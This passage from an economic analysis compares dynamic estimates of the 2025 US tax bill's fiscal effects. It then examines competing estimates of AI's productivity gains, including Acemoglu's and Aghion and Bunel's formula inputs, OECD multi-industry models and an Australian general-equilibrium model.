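Government borrowing takes up savings that could have financed private investment, which pushes up interest rates and leads firms to invest less. Economists call this crowding out. CBO estimates that if federal debt rises by 1% of GDP and stays there, the ten-year Treasury rate eventually rises by almost 0.02 percentage points. In its calculation, firms' cost of funds rises by 0.8 times as much, or 0.016 points. That raises the user cost of capital, the pre-tax return an investment must earn to be worth making, by about 0.13%, and private investment falls by almost 0.1% a year.

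The House bill would have raised debt by about 7% of GDP by 2034. By these rules, that eventually adds 0.14 points to the interest rate and cuts investment by about 0.6% a year. The bill's tax incentives work in the opposite direction, and CBO projects that the two effects on the capital stock cancel out by 2034. CBO also cites recent evidence that lenders may demand more compensation for rising debt than CBO assumes. If so, its estimate would move towards Yale's.

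The Tax Foundation's large estimated saving is partly explained by the absence of crowding out in its model. In the model, the government can borrow any amount without raising the return that lenders require, much as firms in the invented economy could rent any amount of capital at a fixed return. The added debt still holds down national income, because some of the interest goes to lenders abroad. Watson and colleagues estimate that the enacted law raises long-run GDP by 0.7% but national income by only 0.2%.

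JCT averages three models that differ in their degree of crowding out and in their assumptions about what taxpayers expected. In one, people believed the 2017 cuts would expire, so the bill surprises them and they work considerably more. In the other two, people already expected Congress to extend the cuts to some extent, so the bill changes their behaviour less. In the first model, the bill raises GDP by about 0.7% on average over the decade, compared with 0.4% for the average of all three.

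### Why the Council's saving is so large

The Council's assumptions about investment are fairly ordinary. It calculates the user cost of capital with a standard formula:

user cost = (r + δ) × (1 − τz) ÷ (1 − τ),

where r is the interest rate, δ the rate at which equipment wears out, τ the tax rate on profits, and z the present value of the deductions a firm receives for each dollar it invests. In the White House chapter's example, a corporation faces a combined federal and state rate of 25.3%, and z rises from 0.85 to 1 when the firm can deduct the full cost immediately. The user cost falls by 4.8%. The Council uses an elasticity of −1, so investment rises by about 4.8%. CBO's figures on crowding out imply a response of about 0.7% for each 1% change in user cost, which is weaker but not drastically so.

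The Council of Economic Advisers' June 2025 paper, *The One Big Beautiful Bill*, projected that the bill would raise GDP by 4.6 to 4.9% within four years. Even with the Council's elasticity, all the business provisions together raise GDP by only 0.7 to 1.0% after ten years. Most of the difference comes from the individual tax cuts. McBride attributes about half of the four-year gain to households spending their extra income.

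The Council assumes that households spend 40 cents of each extra dollar. CBO uses a similar figure, between 32 and 51 cents depending on the year, so the two disagree about what happens afterwards. In CBO's model, a dollar of extra demand adds $1.15 to output over the first year. The Federal Reserve then keeps interest rates higher to contain inflation, which pushes output below what it would have been without the extra demand and reduces the total gain after two years to 50 cents. The Council projected that the economy would still be far above its baseline in the fourth year.

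The Council describes the baseline as a recession. It argues that if the 2017 cuts had expired, GDP would have been about 4% lower after four years, with 6.1 million fewer jobs, so most of the bill's benefit comes from avoiding that slump. It defends its spending assumption as cautious because studies that measure the effects of tax cuts directly tend to find larger effects. It says its investment elasticity is the usual benchmark in economic theory and the one it used in 2017, and that a more elaborate model of firms' decisions produces almost the same effect for the business provisions.

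That last check doesn't cover the individual tax cuts, which account for most of the projected growth. McBride, whose organisation produced the second most favourable estimate, finds that the Council overstated the individual tax cuts by about 10% because it ignored tax increases elsewhere in the bill, and that counting the spending cuts would shrink the stimulus by about another 20%. Gale and Pomerleau add that the Council ignored tighter limits on deductions for mortgage interest and local taxes, which make housing investment more expensive. They also criticised an earlier Council paper for treating temporary provisions as permanent, but the Senate's version of the bill made the main ones permanent, which largely resolved that objection.

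The Council also left out the effect of higher debt on interest rates, an omission CRFB considers a central flaw. According to McBride, the bill would still add $1.1 trillion to deficits under the Council's own growth figures. The claim that federal debt would fall to 94% of GDP by 2034 also depends on savings from tariffs, deregulation and other spending cuts.

### More work and less revenue

Penn Wharton is the only group that finds that economic effects raise the primary deficit, and it does so despite projecting higher GDP. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The House-Passed Reconciliation Bill (OBBBA)* (2025), hours worked are 0.9% higher and GDP is 0.4% higher in 2034. Cuts to Medicaid and food assistance leave poorer households less protected, so they work longer and save more. Higher earners receive large tax cuts and work slightly less. Revenue falls because the added hours are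 taxed at low rates and the lost hours at high rates. Some families also reduce their hours to requalify for Medicaid, which raises spending.

This result depends on modelling many kinds of household. A model with one average worker would automatically turn the extra 0.9% of hours into extra revenue. The Tax Foundation's estimate was sensitive to a different modelling detail. In February 2026 Watson and colleagues corrected a fault in the housing part of its model, which lowered their estimate of the law's long-run effect on GDP from 1.2% to 0.7%. That correction of 0.5 percentage points was as large as CBO's entire estimate of the average GDP gain from the House bill.

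### Thirty years ahead

Long-run estimates need an assumption about how the debt stops growing relative to the economy. Without one, many models in which households and lenders look ahead have no consistent solution, because nobody would keep lending to a government whose debt rises without limit. The Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that Congress will eventually introduce a broad value-added tax, and allows for some risk that foreign lenders become less willing to buy US debt before then. With these assumptions, its *President Trump-Signed Reconciliation Bill (OBBBA)* estimates that the law lowers GDP by 4.6% in 2054, mainly because the capital stock is 8.3% smaller. The estimated loss was 1.5% for the House bill with its temporary provisions expiring on schedule.

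The Tax Foundation's model projects federal debt at 190% of GDP after 35 years, almost 28 points above its baseline, but GDP still 0.7% higher. The two long-run results differ by more than five points of GDP. They depend on how lenders would react to debt levels the United States has never reached, so recent data are little help in choosing between them.

### CBO's 2026 estimate of the enacted law

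CBO published its dynamic estimate of the final law in February 2026, and CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* breaks it down. Growth reduces primary deficits by $280 billion from 2025 to 2034, but higher interest rates add $405 billion to interest costs. The net $125 billion raises the law's total cost from $4.1 trillion to $4.2 trillion. Over 2026 to 2035, the first ten full years, the total is $4.7 trillion. In 2026, when the tax cuts raise spending, CBO estimates that GDP is 0.9% higher than it would be without the law. The gain is 0.5% in 2029 and about 0.7% after that.

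The saving from growth is more than three times what CBO found for the House bill. The permanent investment deductions probably account for part of the increase, but CBO also changed its method for linking interest rates to investment, so the difference between the two scores can't be attributed to the Senate's amendments alone.

Groups that disagree about the feedback can still reach similar totals. Independent estimates of the enacted law's total cost, including interest, range from $4.1 trillion to $4.8 trillion. The Tax Foundation's estimate is the lowest. It estimates that growth will cover about a fifth of the cost, but it starts from a high conventional figure of $5.1 trillion.

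The choice of baseline affects the estimated cost more than any of the feedback estimates do. Every figure so far is based on the assumption that the 2017 tax cuts would otherwise expire. Senate Republicans scored their bill partly against current policy, under which extending an existing tax cut costs nothing. Watson and colleagues calculate that this would reduce the ten-year cost of the tax provisions from $5.2 trillion to about $1 trillion without any change in the economy.

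### What carries over to AI

Much of this applies to estimates of AI's effect on public finances. They can also be positive or negative depending on whether they include interest and how easily firms can finance new investment. Penn Wharton's result, like Bastani and colleagues' for the European Union, depends on whose income grows as well as how much output grows.

The main difference from AI is that a tax law's provisions are written down, so modellers start from the same policy change. JCT, the Tax Policy Center, the Tax Foundation and Penn Wharton put the conventional cost of the House tax provisions between $3.8 trillion and $4.1 trillion, a spread of about 8%, so almost all of their disagreement over feedback concerns how people and markets would respond. With AI, the size of the change is itself uncertain. The estimates of added productivity in the first section differ roughly ninefold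 between Acemoglu and the upper end of the OECD range, before accounting for investment or interest rates. Two AI estimates can also agree by accident, if one combines a large productivity gain with a weak response and the other does the reverse. Readers can detect this only if the modeller publishes the assumed productivity gain separately, as JCT does with its conventional score.

CRFB has proposed a way for Congress to rely less on growth forecasts. Income tax brackets now rise each year with inflation. Under the proposal, they would rise with the growth of GDP in current dollars, minus the real growth that forecasters had expected. If the economy grew one point less than expected, the brackets would rise by one point less, more income would fall into higher brackets, and the government would recover some of the missing revenue. But if AI made output grow quickly while wages stagnated,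 the brackets would rise faster than wages, and revenue from wages would fall just as the labour share was shrinking.

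## One formula that gives 0.7% or 6.8%

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimated that AI would raise TFP by 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's 0.66%. They used Acemoglu's formula, which multiplies four numbers, so the whole difference comes from their inputs.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes slightly cheaper, TFP in the whole economy rises by the percentage saving times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of GDP and software makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1%. (When industries buy from one another, the correct weight is the activity's sales divided by GDP, which can be larger than its share of GDP.)

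Firms will do more of whatever has become cheaper, workers will change jobs, and other prices will move, but these changes barely affect the total gain when the saving is small, so the theorem leaves them out. Firms were already using the cheapest mix of tasks, so shifting a little work from one task to another would have left their costs almost unchanged. The extra gain from rearranging work is therefore tiny compared with the saving. In the invented economy, 2% of tasks became 30% cheaper, so the theorem gives a gain of 0.6%, about the same as the rise in output when the stock of machines was fixed.

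The theorem is only an approximation for large savings, because the weights change as costs fall. The error is modest at the sizes discussed here. Korinek and colleagues use the same formula to check their scenarios. For their middle scenario, it gives 3.2% and an exact calculation gives 2.9%. Aghion and Bunel's inputs would give about 7.7% instead of 6.8% if the elasticity between tasks were 0.5.

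Market power is a more basic problem. If a firm charges twice what its product costs to make, customers buy too little of it, and a technology that leads the firm to expand raises TFP by more than the theorem predicts. The theorem also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work, not new products, new kinds of work or faster invention.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The formula is

TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour share.

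The first two numbers give the share of GDP that AI affects, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. The last two give the average cost saving on the affected tasks. AI saves labour but not machinery, so Acemoglu's 27% saving on wages cuts the full cost of a task by only about 14%.

The inputs multiply, so the fair way to divide the gap is with logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is 3 times Acemoglu's and their total is 10.3 times his, so exposure accounts for ln 3 ÷ ln 10.3, or 47%, of the gap. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's estimate and changes one input at a time.

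| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap | Acemoglu's total with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% | 2.0% |
| Worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% | |

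MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the same inputs and lets users change them.

The labour shares differ because Aghion and Bunel took their 57% from Acemoglu, who later lowered his to 53.5%. His April 2024 draft put the total gain at 0.71%, the figure that a 57% share produces.

Aghion and Bunel also published a range, from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The low end is Acemoglu's estimate. They call 0.68 points their median estimate, but it uses the highest cost saving they considered plausible and an exposure figure near the top of their range. The midpoints of their input ranges would give 4.3% over ten years, or a little over 0.4 points a year.

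### Which tasks AI can do

Acemoglu's 20% comes from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who judged how much of each task in US occupations a language model could do. Their scale has five levels, which they also scored to make comparisons easier: none of the task (0), under half (0.25), 50 to 90% (0.5), 90 to 99% (0.75) and all of it (1).

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a brief for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, says that Acemoglu read those scores as percentages. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, so he left out the middle level, which he took to mean exactly 50%. Arnon uses the original definitions, includes the middle level with a weight of 70%, and raises the weight on the next level from 75% to 95%, which gives an exposed share of GDP of 40%. That change alone, without any new evidence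 about AI, would close almost a third of the tenfold gap.

Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities an occupation requires instead of its tasks. Such a measure can count a job as exposed because it needs reading and reasoning, even if workers spend most of the day on something else. The 60% is also a share of jobs, not GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume the GDP share would be similar, which is reasonable, since Arnon finds that exposed work makes up 42% of jobs and 40% of labour income. The choice of abilities over tasks matters much more. A third study they cite, which rates tasks, puts exposure in rich countries at 18.5%.

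AI has improved a great deal since those studies. In a 2026 interview quoted by MIT News, Acemoglu described an "acceleration" in late 2025 and early 2026, with AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) becoming much better at coding and simple cognitive work. The rating methods have been slower to change. The instructions for raters in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) still describe a model that takes in text, produces text and has no information about the past year unless someone supplies it. A rater who follows them will miss tasks that an agent could do by operating a computer.

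Some newer measures define exposure differently. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if existing technology can do a substantial part of it well, reliably and at an acceptable cost. It covers robots and ordinary software as well as AI. Using such a figure in Acemoglu's formula and then multiplying by the share of tasks worth automating would exclude the unprofitable tasks twice.

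### Which of those tasks are worth automating

Both estimates of profitability start from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who compared the cost of computer vision systems with the wages of the people who now do the same work. At current costs, US firms would save money on 23% of the tasks these systems could do. Acemoglu applied that share to all exposed tasks and held it constant for ten years.

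Aghion and Bunel objected that costs will keep falling. Svanberg and colleagues project that the profitable share would reach about 50% after a decade if costs fall by 22% a year, a rate estimated from the price of computing, and 80% if costs halve every year. Aghion and Bunel add that the share for generative AI could be higher still, because AI has improved faster at language than at vision.

The assumption that costs will stay the same for ten years is hard to defend. But even if they fall by 22% a year, which makes a system 92% cheaper after ten years, the share of tasks worth automating only about doubles in these projections. Cheaper computing also doesn't remove the cost of connecting a system to a firm's records or having people check its work. Fortune (2026) quotes Acemoglu in August as saying that the tools need "a lot of detailed babysitting".

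Data on AI use are closer to his figure than to theirs, though use is not the same as automation. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (July 2026) identified 7,159 tasks on which AI could save at least a quarter of the time, and compared them with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work. About 79% of these tasks had little or no use, and the other 21% had more. The 21% is a minimum, since many people use other companies' models, but a few conversations about a task are also far from automating it. AI Frontiers cites Census Bureau data from before May 2026 showing that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors used AI.

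Low use of AI after three or four years does not settle what will be profitable after ten. Acemoglu has changed his view of the technology but not of adoption. In an October 2026 interview, cited in a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged that agents had arrived sooner than he expected but said that firms were still slow to adopt them. In his July essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he predicts that AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years, compared with the 4.6% that his 2024 inputs gave.

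### How much each task saves

The savings estimate comes from experiments in which some workers used AI and others didn't. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT made people 40% faster at short professional writing tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) found that customer service agents resolved 14% more problems when their software suggested replies. Acemoglu averaged the two results to get 27%. He left out a study by Peng and colleagues (2023), in which programmers with an AI assistant were 56% faster, because it tested a single narrow task.

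Aghion and Bunel added back the study of programmers. They also used a later result from the customer service study, a gain of about 25% after a few months. The average of 56%, 40% and 25% is about 40%. Both choices are defensible, and together they account for about a sixth of the gap between the two estimates.

Both calculations treat a percentage rise in output as the same percentage fall in cost. An agent who resolves 14% more problems an hour spends 12% less time on each, so the cost per problem falls by 12%. The difference is small in this case but grows with the size of the gain. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks in which each year of progress in the leading models cut the time per task by 8%. It then puts a productivity gain of 175% into Acemoglu's formula in place of his 27%. But someone who gets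 175% more done in the same time saves 64% of the time on each task, and no saving can exceed 100%. With the other inputs unchanged, 64% raises Acemoglu's total to 1.6%, while 175% would raise it to more than 4%.

Estimates from actual use are higher. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post on the subject, contrasts Acemoglu's figure with one from Anthropic, which used records of Claude conversations to estimate a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. People bring AI the work it is good at, however, so savings in those conversations probably overstate what it would save on other exposed tasks. Workers' own reports also point to larger gains. Apollo's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity*, an investment firm's summary table, includes an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that time savings had already raised productivity by 1.1% by 2024. That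 would exceed Acemoglu's total for the whole decade, if workers used all the time they saved to produce more. (The table should be used with care. It lists Aghion and Bunel at 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, well below the 0.68 in their paper.)

The evidence since 2024 therefore supports higher values for exposure and savings, but the share of exposed tasks worth automating remains uncertain. With 40% exposure, 40% savings and a labour share of 53.5%, the formula gives a gain of 2.0% if 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating and 4.3% if half are.

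### Hard tasks and harmful ones

Acemoglu expects even his own estimate to be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks, like transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. Hard tasks, like diagnosing a persistent cough, depend on context, and it may never be clear whether they were done well. AI then has no reliable signal to learn from, so it can copy what people usually do but can't easily do better. Allowing for hard tasks lowered the estimate in his April 2024 draft from 0.71% to 0.55%.

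This objection applies more strongly to Aghion and Bunel. They apply savings from writing, programming and customer service, three of the things AI does best, to 60% of the economy. The wider the definition of exposure, the less likely it is that the average exposed task resembles those three. Korinek holds the opposing view, described in AI Frontiers, that difficulty is a continuum and AI will keep progressing to harder tasks. AI's success in medical licensing exams supports him, but exam questions have agreed answers, so a good score is weak evidence of how AI would perform in work where nobody finds out for years whether a decision was right.

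Even tasks that AI can do may take a long time to change. In the July essay, Acemoglu points to a speech recognition program, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, that was 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got little from the technology for the next twenty years because of corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

Acemoglu also warns that some of the new work AI creates will be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. Companies pay for this work, so it adds to GDP, but it makes the public worse off. GDP could then grow more than his formula predicts while the public benefits less. He hopes for larger gains from new tasks in which AI gives workers information they can act on. One of his examples is a tool that tells teachers which pupils are likely to struggle.

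### Electricity, computers and new ideas

Aghion and Bunel make their other estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as earlier technologies did. Annual labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, when factories adopted electricity. US growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007, as firms adopted computers and the internet. An equal effect from AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

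Those figures are for labour productivity, while the formula gives TFP. Once capital has fully adjusted, a TFP gain of 0.68 points a year corresponds to about 1.1 points of labour productivity, so the two methods agree more closely than they appear to from the published numbers.

The comparison is weaker on timing. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. At first, factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the central shaft that drove every machine. The gains came in the 1910s and 1920s, after each machine had its own small motor and engineers could lay out the factory as an assembly line. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's gains are due about now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the 2050s. Two successful technologies are also a small and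 favourable sample, and growth in the United States fell to 1.0% a year once the computer boom ended.

Aghion and Bunel think their estimates may be too low because they leave out AI's effect on research. Their examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain why this effect could matter more than any one-off saving. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were buying their first bulbs. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. If AI resembles the microscope, it could raise growth for much longer than ten years. But researchers still have to test what AI proposes. Korinek and colleagues, who model this effect, find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030.

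Aghion and Bunel also give a reason why their estimate might be too high. They blame part of the slowdown after 2005 on a few large technology companies that came to control whole sectors and discouraged new firms from entering. Some of the same companies already dominate the data and computing power that AI needs.

### Penn Wharton's 1.5% by 2035

Arnon's estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model lies between the two, with TFP and GDP both 1.5% higher by 2035. It uses the same formula with 40% exposure, Svanberg and colleagues' 23%, and a saving of 25%, the rough average of seven studies. The brief doesn't state a labour share, but with Aghion and Bunel's 57%, these inputs give 1.3%, about twice Acemoglu's figure. Nearly all of the increase comes from the different reading of the exposure ratings, since Arnon's saving is slightly lower than Acemoglu's.

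Arnon then lets the inputs change over time. The share of GDP that AI affects grows from just under 10% to about 15% over two decades, as more tasks become profitable and the most exposed industries expand. The average saving rises to 40% over a longer period. Arnon also includes the share of profitable uses that firms have adopted by each date, which neither Acemoglu nor Aghion and Bunel do. Arnon bases this share on the spread of personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones, which 40% to 50% of workers were using within ten years of launch. The 1.5% in 2035 therefore reflects better technology than today's but incomplete adoption.

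The adoption term also makes the estimated effect vary over time. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 in the early 2030s, before the effect fades to a little under 0.04. The total gain reaches almost 3% in 2055 and 3.7% in 2075. If Arnon includes tasks of which AI can do less than half, exposure rises to 48% and the 2075 gain to 4.4%. The estimate leaves out changes in product quality, new products and tasks, and any effect of AI on innovation.

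## OECD and Australian models that link industries

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings on tasks, but leaves out how demand responds when products become cheaper and what happens to firms that buy from the industries AI improves. In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief applied similar inputs to each industry separately, then put the results into a general-equilibrium model in which industries buy from one another. They estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual US TFP growth, four to nine times Acemoglu's estimate.

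### From one worker's gain to a whole industry's

The calculation for each industry is

TFP gain = gain on an exposed task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms that adopt AI.

The main scenarios use a 30% gain on exposed tasks. In the *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief list seven studies with an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the studies of programmers. They consider 30% cautious because some of those studies report time saved and others report extra output. Converting all the results to extra output raises the average to 57%, or 41% without programming. Using 41% would make the gain in every industry more than a third larger.

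Unlike Acemoglu, they don't multiply by the labour share. They argue that a programmer who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office, so the saving applies to capital as well as wages. In Acemoglu's formula that change alone would nearly double the result.

The exposure figures come from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Acemoglu also used. The ratings cover language models as they were in 2023, both alone and with extra software built around them. Between 50% and 80% of tasks are exposed in finance, information technology and professional services, depending on which version is used, compared with roughly 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The OECD economists assume that either 23% or 40% of firms use AI after ten years. They based the lower figure on the spread of electricity and the higher one on the spread of computers and the internet.

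Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, report ten-year productivity gains of 1 to 2% in manual industries and 15 to 20% in knowledge-intensive services. An industry with 80% exposure and 40% adoption gains only 9.6% (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4), so a gain of 15% requires more than 60% of its firms to adopt AI. One of the scenarios does assume that knowledge-intensive industries adopt AI faster than the rest.

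### Purchased inputs and extra capital

Links between industries increase the total gain from AI. Suppose accountants sell services worth 40, half to households and half to manufacturers. The manufacturers add 60 of their own work to the 20 they buy, and sell the result to households for 80. GDP is the 100 that households spend, while total sales are 120. If AI lets both industries produce 5% more from the same inputs, the gain is about 5% of 120, or 6% of GDP. Without the link it would be 5%, because manufacturers would benefit only from their own use of AI and not from cheaper accounting.

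Extra capital raises labour productivity further, but the OECD model doesn't calculate this effect. The model combines labour and capital in a single input, so firms in it can't respond to AI by investing. The OECD economists instead multiply the TFP gain by 1.5, a standard long-run figure, to estimate that AI adds 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth. This assumes that firms can finance all the investment they want and complete it within ten years.

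### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described in the 1960s how fast progress in one industry can leave the economy growing slowly. If a television factory doubles its output per worker and raises wages, a salon has to raise wages too or its barbers will leave, even though they cut no more hair than before. Haircuts become more expensive relative to televisions. If people respond by buying many more televisions, the factory keeps its share of spending. If they already have enough televisions, a growing share goes to haircuts, and overall growth slows towards the pace of haircutting.

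Similarly, TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%, according to the OECD economists' slides on *Miracle or Myth?*.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between the products of different industries. The effect is a drag only if this elasticity is below one, because spending then shifts towards the industries that improved least. If it is above one, the economy gains more than the average of its industries.

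The OECD economists also vary whether workers and capital can change industries. Keeping workers in the fastest-improving industries might seem to help, but Filippucci and colleagues prove that it makes the drag worse. Their proof uses a simple economy in which labour is the only input. If s is an industry's initial share of spending, g its productivity after AI divided by its productivity before, and σ the elasticity, then output is multiplied by

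- [Σ s × g^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)) if workers can move, and
- [Σ s × g^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) if they cannot.

The table applies these formulas to one of the OECD's more extreme scenarios, in which AI doubles productivity in the most exposed industries and raises it by 14% elsewhere. The calculation assumes that the most exposed industries start with a quarter of all spending, and it leaves out purchased inputs.

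| Elasticity between industries | Total gain if workers can move | Total gain if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| 1 | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| 0.5 | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| 0.2 | 28.4% | 21.4% |

Low substitution does little economic harm as long as workers can move between industries. With an elasticity of 0.2, the price of the most exposed industries' output falls by 43% relative to other prices, and their share of spending falls from 25% to 17.5%. Workers they no longer need move to other industries and increase output there. If those workers have to stay, the exposed industries produce far more than people want, their relative price falls by 94%, and their share of spending drops to 3.4%.

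The published scenarios show the same pattern. In the two main scenarios without frictions, the elasticity is close to one and workers and capital move freely, so the drag is negligible. The scenario used for the table combines very low substitution with workers and capital that cannot move, and the drag removes a third of the gain. The drag disappears when AI also improves robots, because manual industries then gain as well.

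The severe case seems unlikely over a decade, since many workers change jobs in that time anyway. Low substitution is more plausible. Filippucci and colleagues suggest that demand may respond weakly to price for legal services and accounting, which are among the services AI should make cheaper. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), the published version of the US estimate, concludes that the drag is small if industries' products substitute easily for one another or if workers and capital can move.

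### Later OECD estimates

The OECD's estimates have risen since 2024, especially at the upper end. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates the US gain at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year. The 2026 estimate covers 65 US industries and reaches 0.9 points.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues extended the method to the G7 countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* and added a faster adoption path based on how mobile phones spread. They count only firms that use AI in core business functions, which excludes a firm whose staff occasionally draft an email with it. They project adoption rates for 2034 of 30 to 60% in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, and 15 to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. Britain and Japan had no comparable survey, so the economists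 estimated current adoption there from digital infrastructure, skills and the mix of industries.

| Estimate | Year | Country | Quantity | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 2024 | United States | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 2024 | United States | labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 2025 | United States, Britain | labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
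| Filippucci and colleagues | 2025 | Italy, Japan | labour productivity | 0.2–0.8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 2026 | United States | TFP | up to 0.9 |

Part of the difference between countries comes from what they produce. The five industries most exposed to AI make up about a quarter of the US economy and 23% of the UK economy, but only around 15% of the economies of Japan, Italy and Germany.

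Including trade also changes the estimates. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) links 76 economies through trade and estimates that AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. A country whose firms adopt little AI still gains from cheaper imports of software and financial services. But if it exports these services, it earns less from them because world prices fall, and its competitors' costs fall faster than its own. Lagging countries may also learn from trading partners that adopt AI earlier.

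### The Australian model

The OECD economists calculate each industry's gain before they run their model, so AI use in the model can't respond to wages and prices. In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, Lennox and Dixon (2026) let AI use respond to both. They use a computable general-equilibrium model of Australia, which is a general-equilibrium model based on a country's data and solved numerically. It covers 45 industries and 97 occupations. Lennox and Dixon compare the economy projected for 2050 without generative AI with the same economy after full adoption.

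Firms assign each task to a worker alone, a worker with AI, or equipment running AI, whichever is cheapest. Suppose a worker costs 40 per task, equipment costs 30, and AI services add 2 to either. If AI makes the worker 30% more productive, the assisted task costs 42/1.3, or 32.3. If the equipment is only 90% as productive as an unaided worker, the automated task costs 32/0.9, or 35.6, so the firm keeps the worker. If the wage then rises by 13%, the assisted task costs 36.3 and the firm automates it. In the model, AI raises wages relative to equipment prices, so making workers more productive can lead some firms to replace them.

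In the main simulation, AI assists workers in 46.7% of the tasks they used to do alone and takes over another 9.1%. GDP rises by 29.8%, which Lennox and Dixon interpret as the gain over about two decades, or 1.3% a year. That annual rate is about the top of the OECD's range for the United States, but it lasts twice as long.

AI's effect on tasks directly accounts for 10.1 points of the gain, and additional capital provides the other 19.7. GDP therefore rises by about three times the direct gain, compared with 1.5 times in the OECD's calculation. The OECD's multiplier assumes capital's share of income stays the same, but in the Australian model automation moves tasks from workers to equipment, and the labour share falls from 60% to 52.4%. The invented economy showed the same effect when capital was freely available.

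Australians have to pay for that capital, so investment rises from 34.5% to 40.7% of GDP and consumption, which Lennox and Dixon use to measure welfare, rises by only 16.2%. Imports of hardware and AI development make up 55% of the cost of the model's AI services.

### Wages and occupations in Australia

Labour receives 52.4% of a GDP that is 29.8% larger, so total pay rises by about 13%, while the number of workers doesn't change. Pay rises in nearly every occupation, most in manual ones and least in clerical ones, but falls slightly for keyboard operators. Inequality between occupations increases a little. The Gini index, which is zero when everyone earns the same, rises from 0.155 to 0.163. Lennox and Dixon think the shift of income towards owners of capital may matter more for distribution.

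Changes in employment range from a 22% fall in some office occupations to a 13% rise in some manual ones. In a workforce of 17.3 million, clerical and administrative work loses 187,000 jobs and skilled trades gain 124,000. These shifts are moderate by past standards. In the decade to 2024, seven occupations shrank by more than 15% and 21 grew by more than 50%, although total employment also grew.

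Much more changes within occupations, where firms reorganise about two thirds of all work, mostly by giving people AI to use on tasks they already do. To produce the old level of output, firms would need about 4.7 million fewer workers (27% of the workforce). The growth in output then creates the same number of jobs, because the model fixes total employment and lets wages adjust until everyone has work.

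Baumol's effect appears in the Australian results too. Education, health and personal services use a lot of AI but face weak growth in demand, so workers leave them for industries such as mining and manufacturing, where AI brings smaller gains or demand is stronger. Lennox and Dixon call the effect modest and attribute this to AI exposure being fairly even across the economy. Their choice of 0.9 for the elasticity of substitution between consumer products must also contribute, because there is almost no drag at that value. They did not report results for lower values.

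### What the Australian result is most sensitive to

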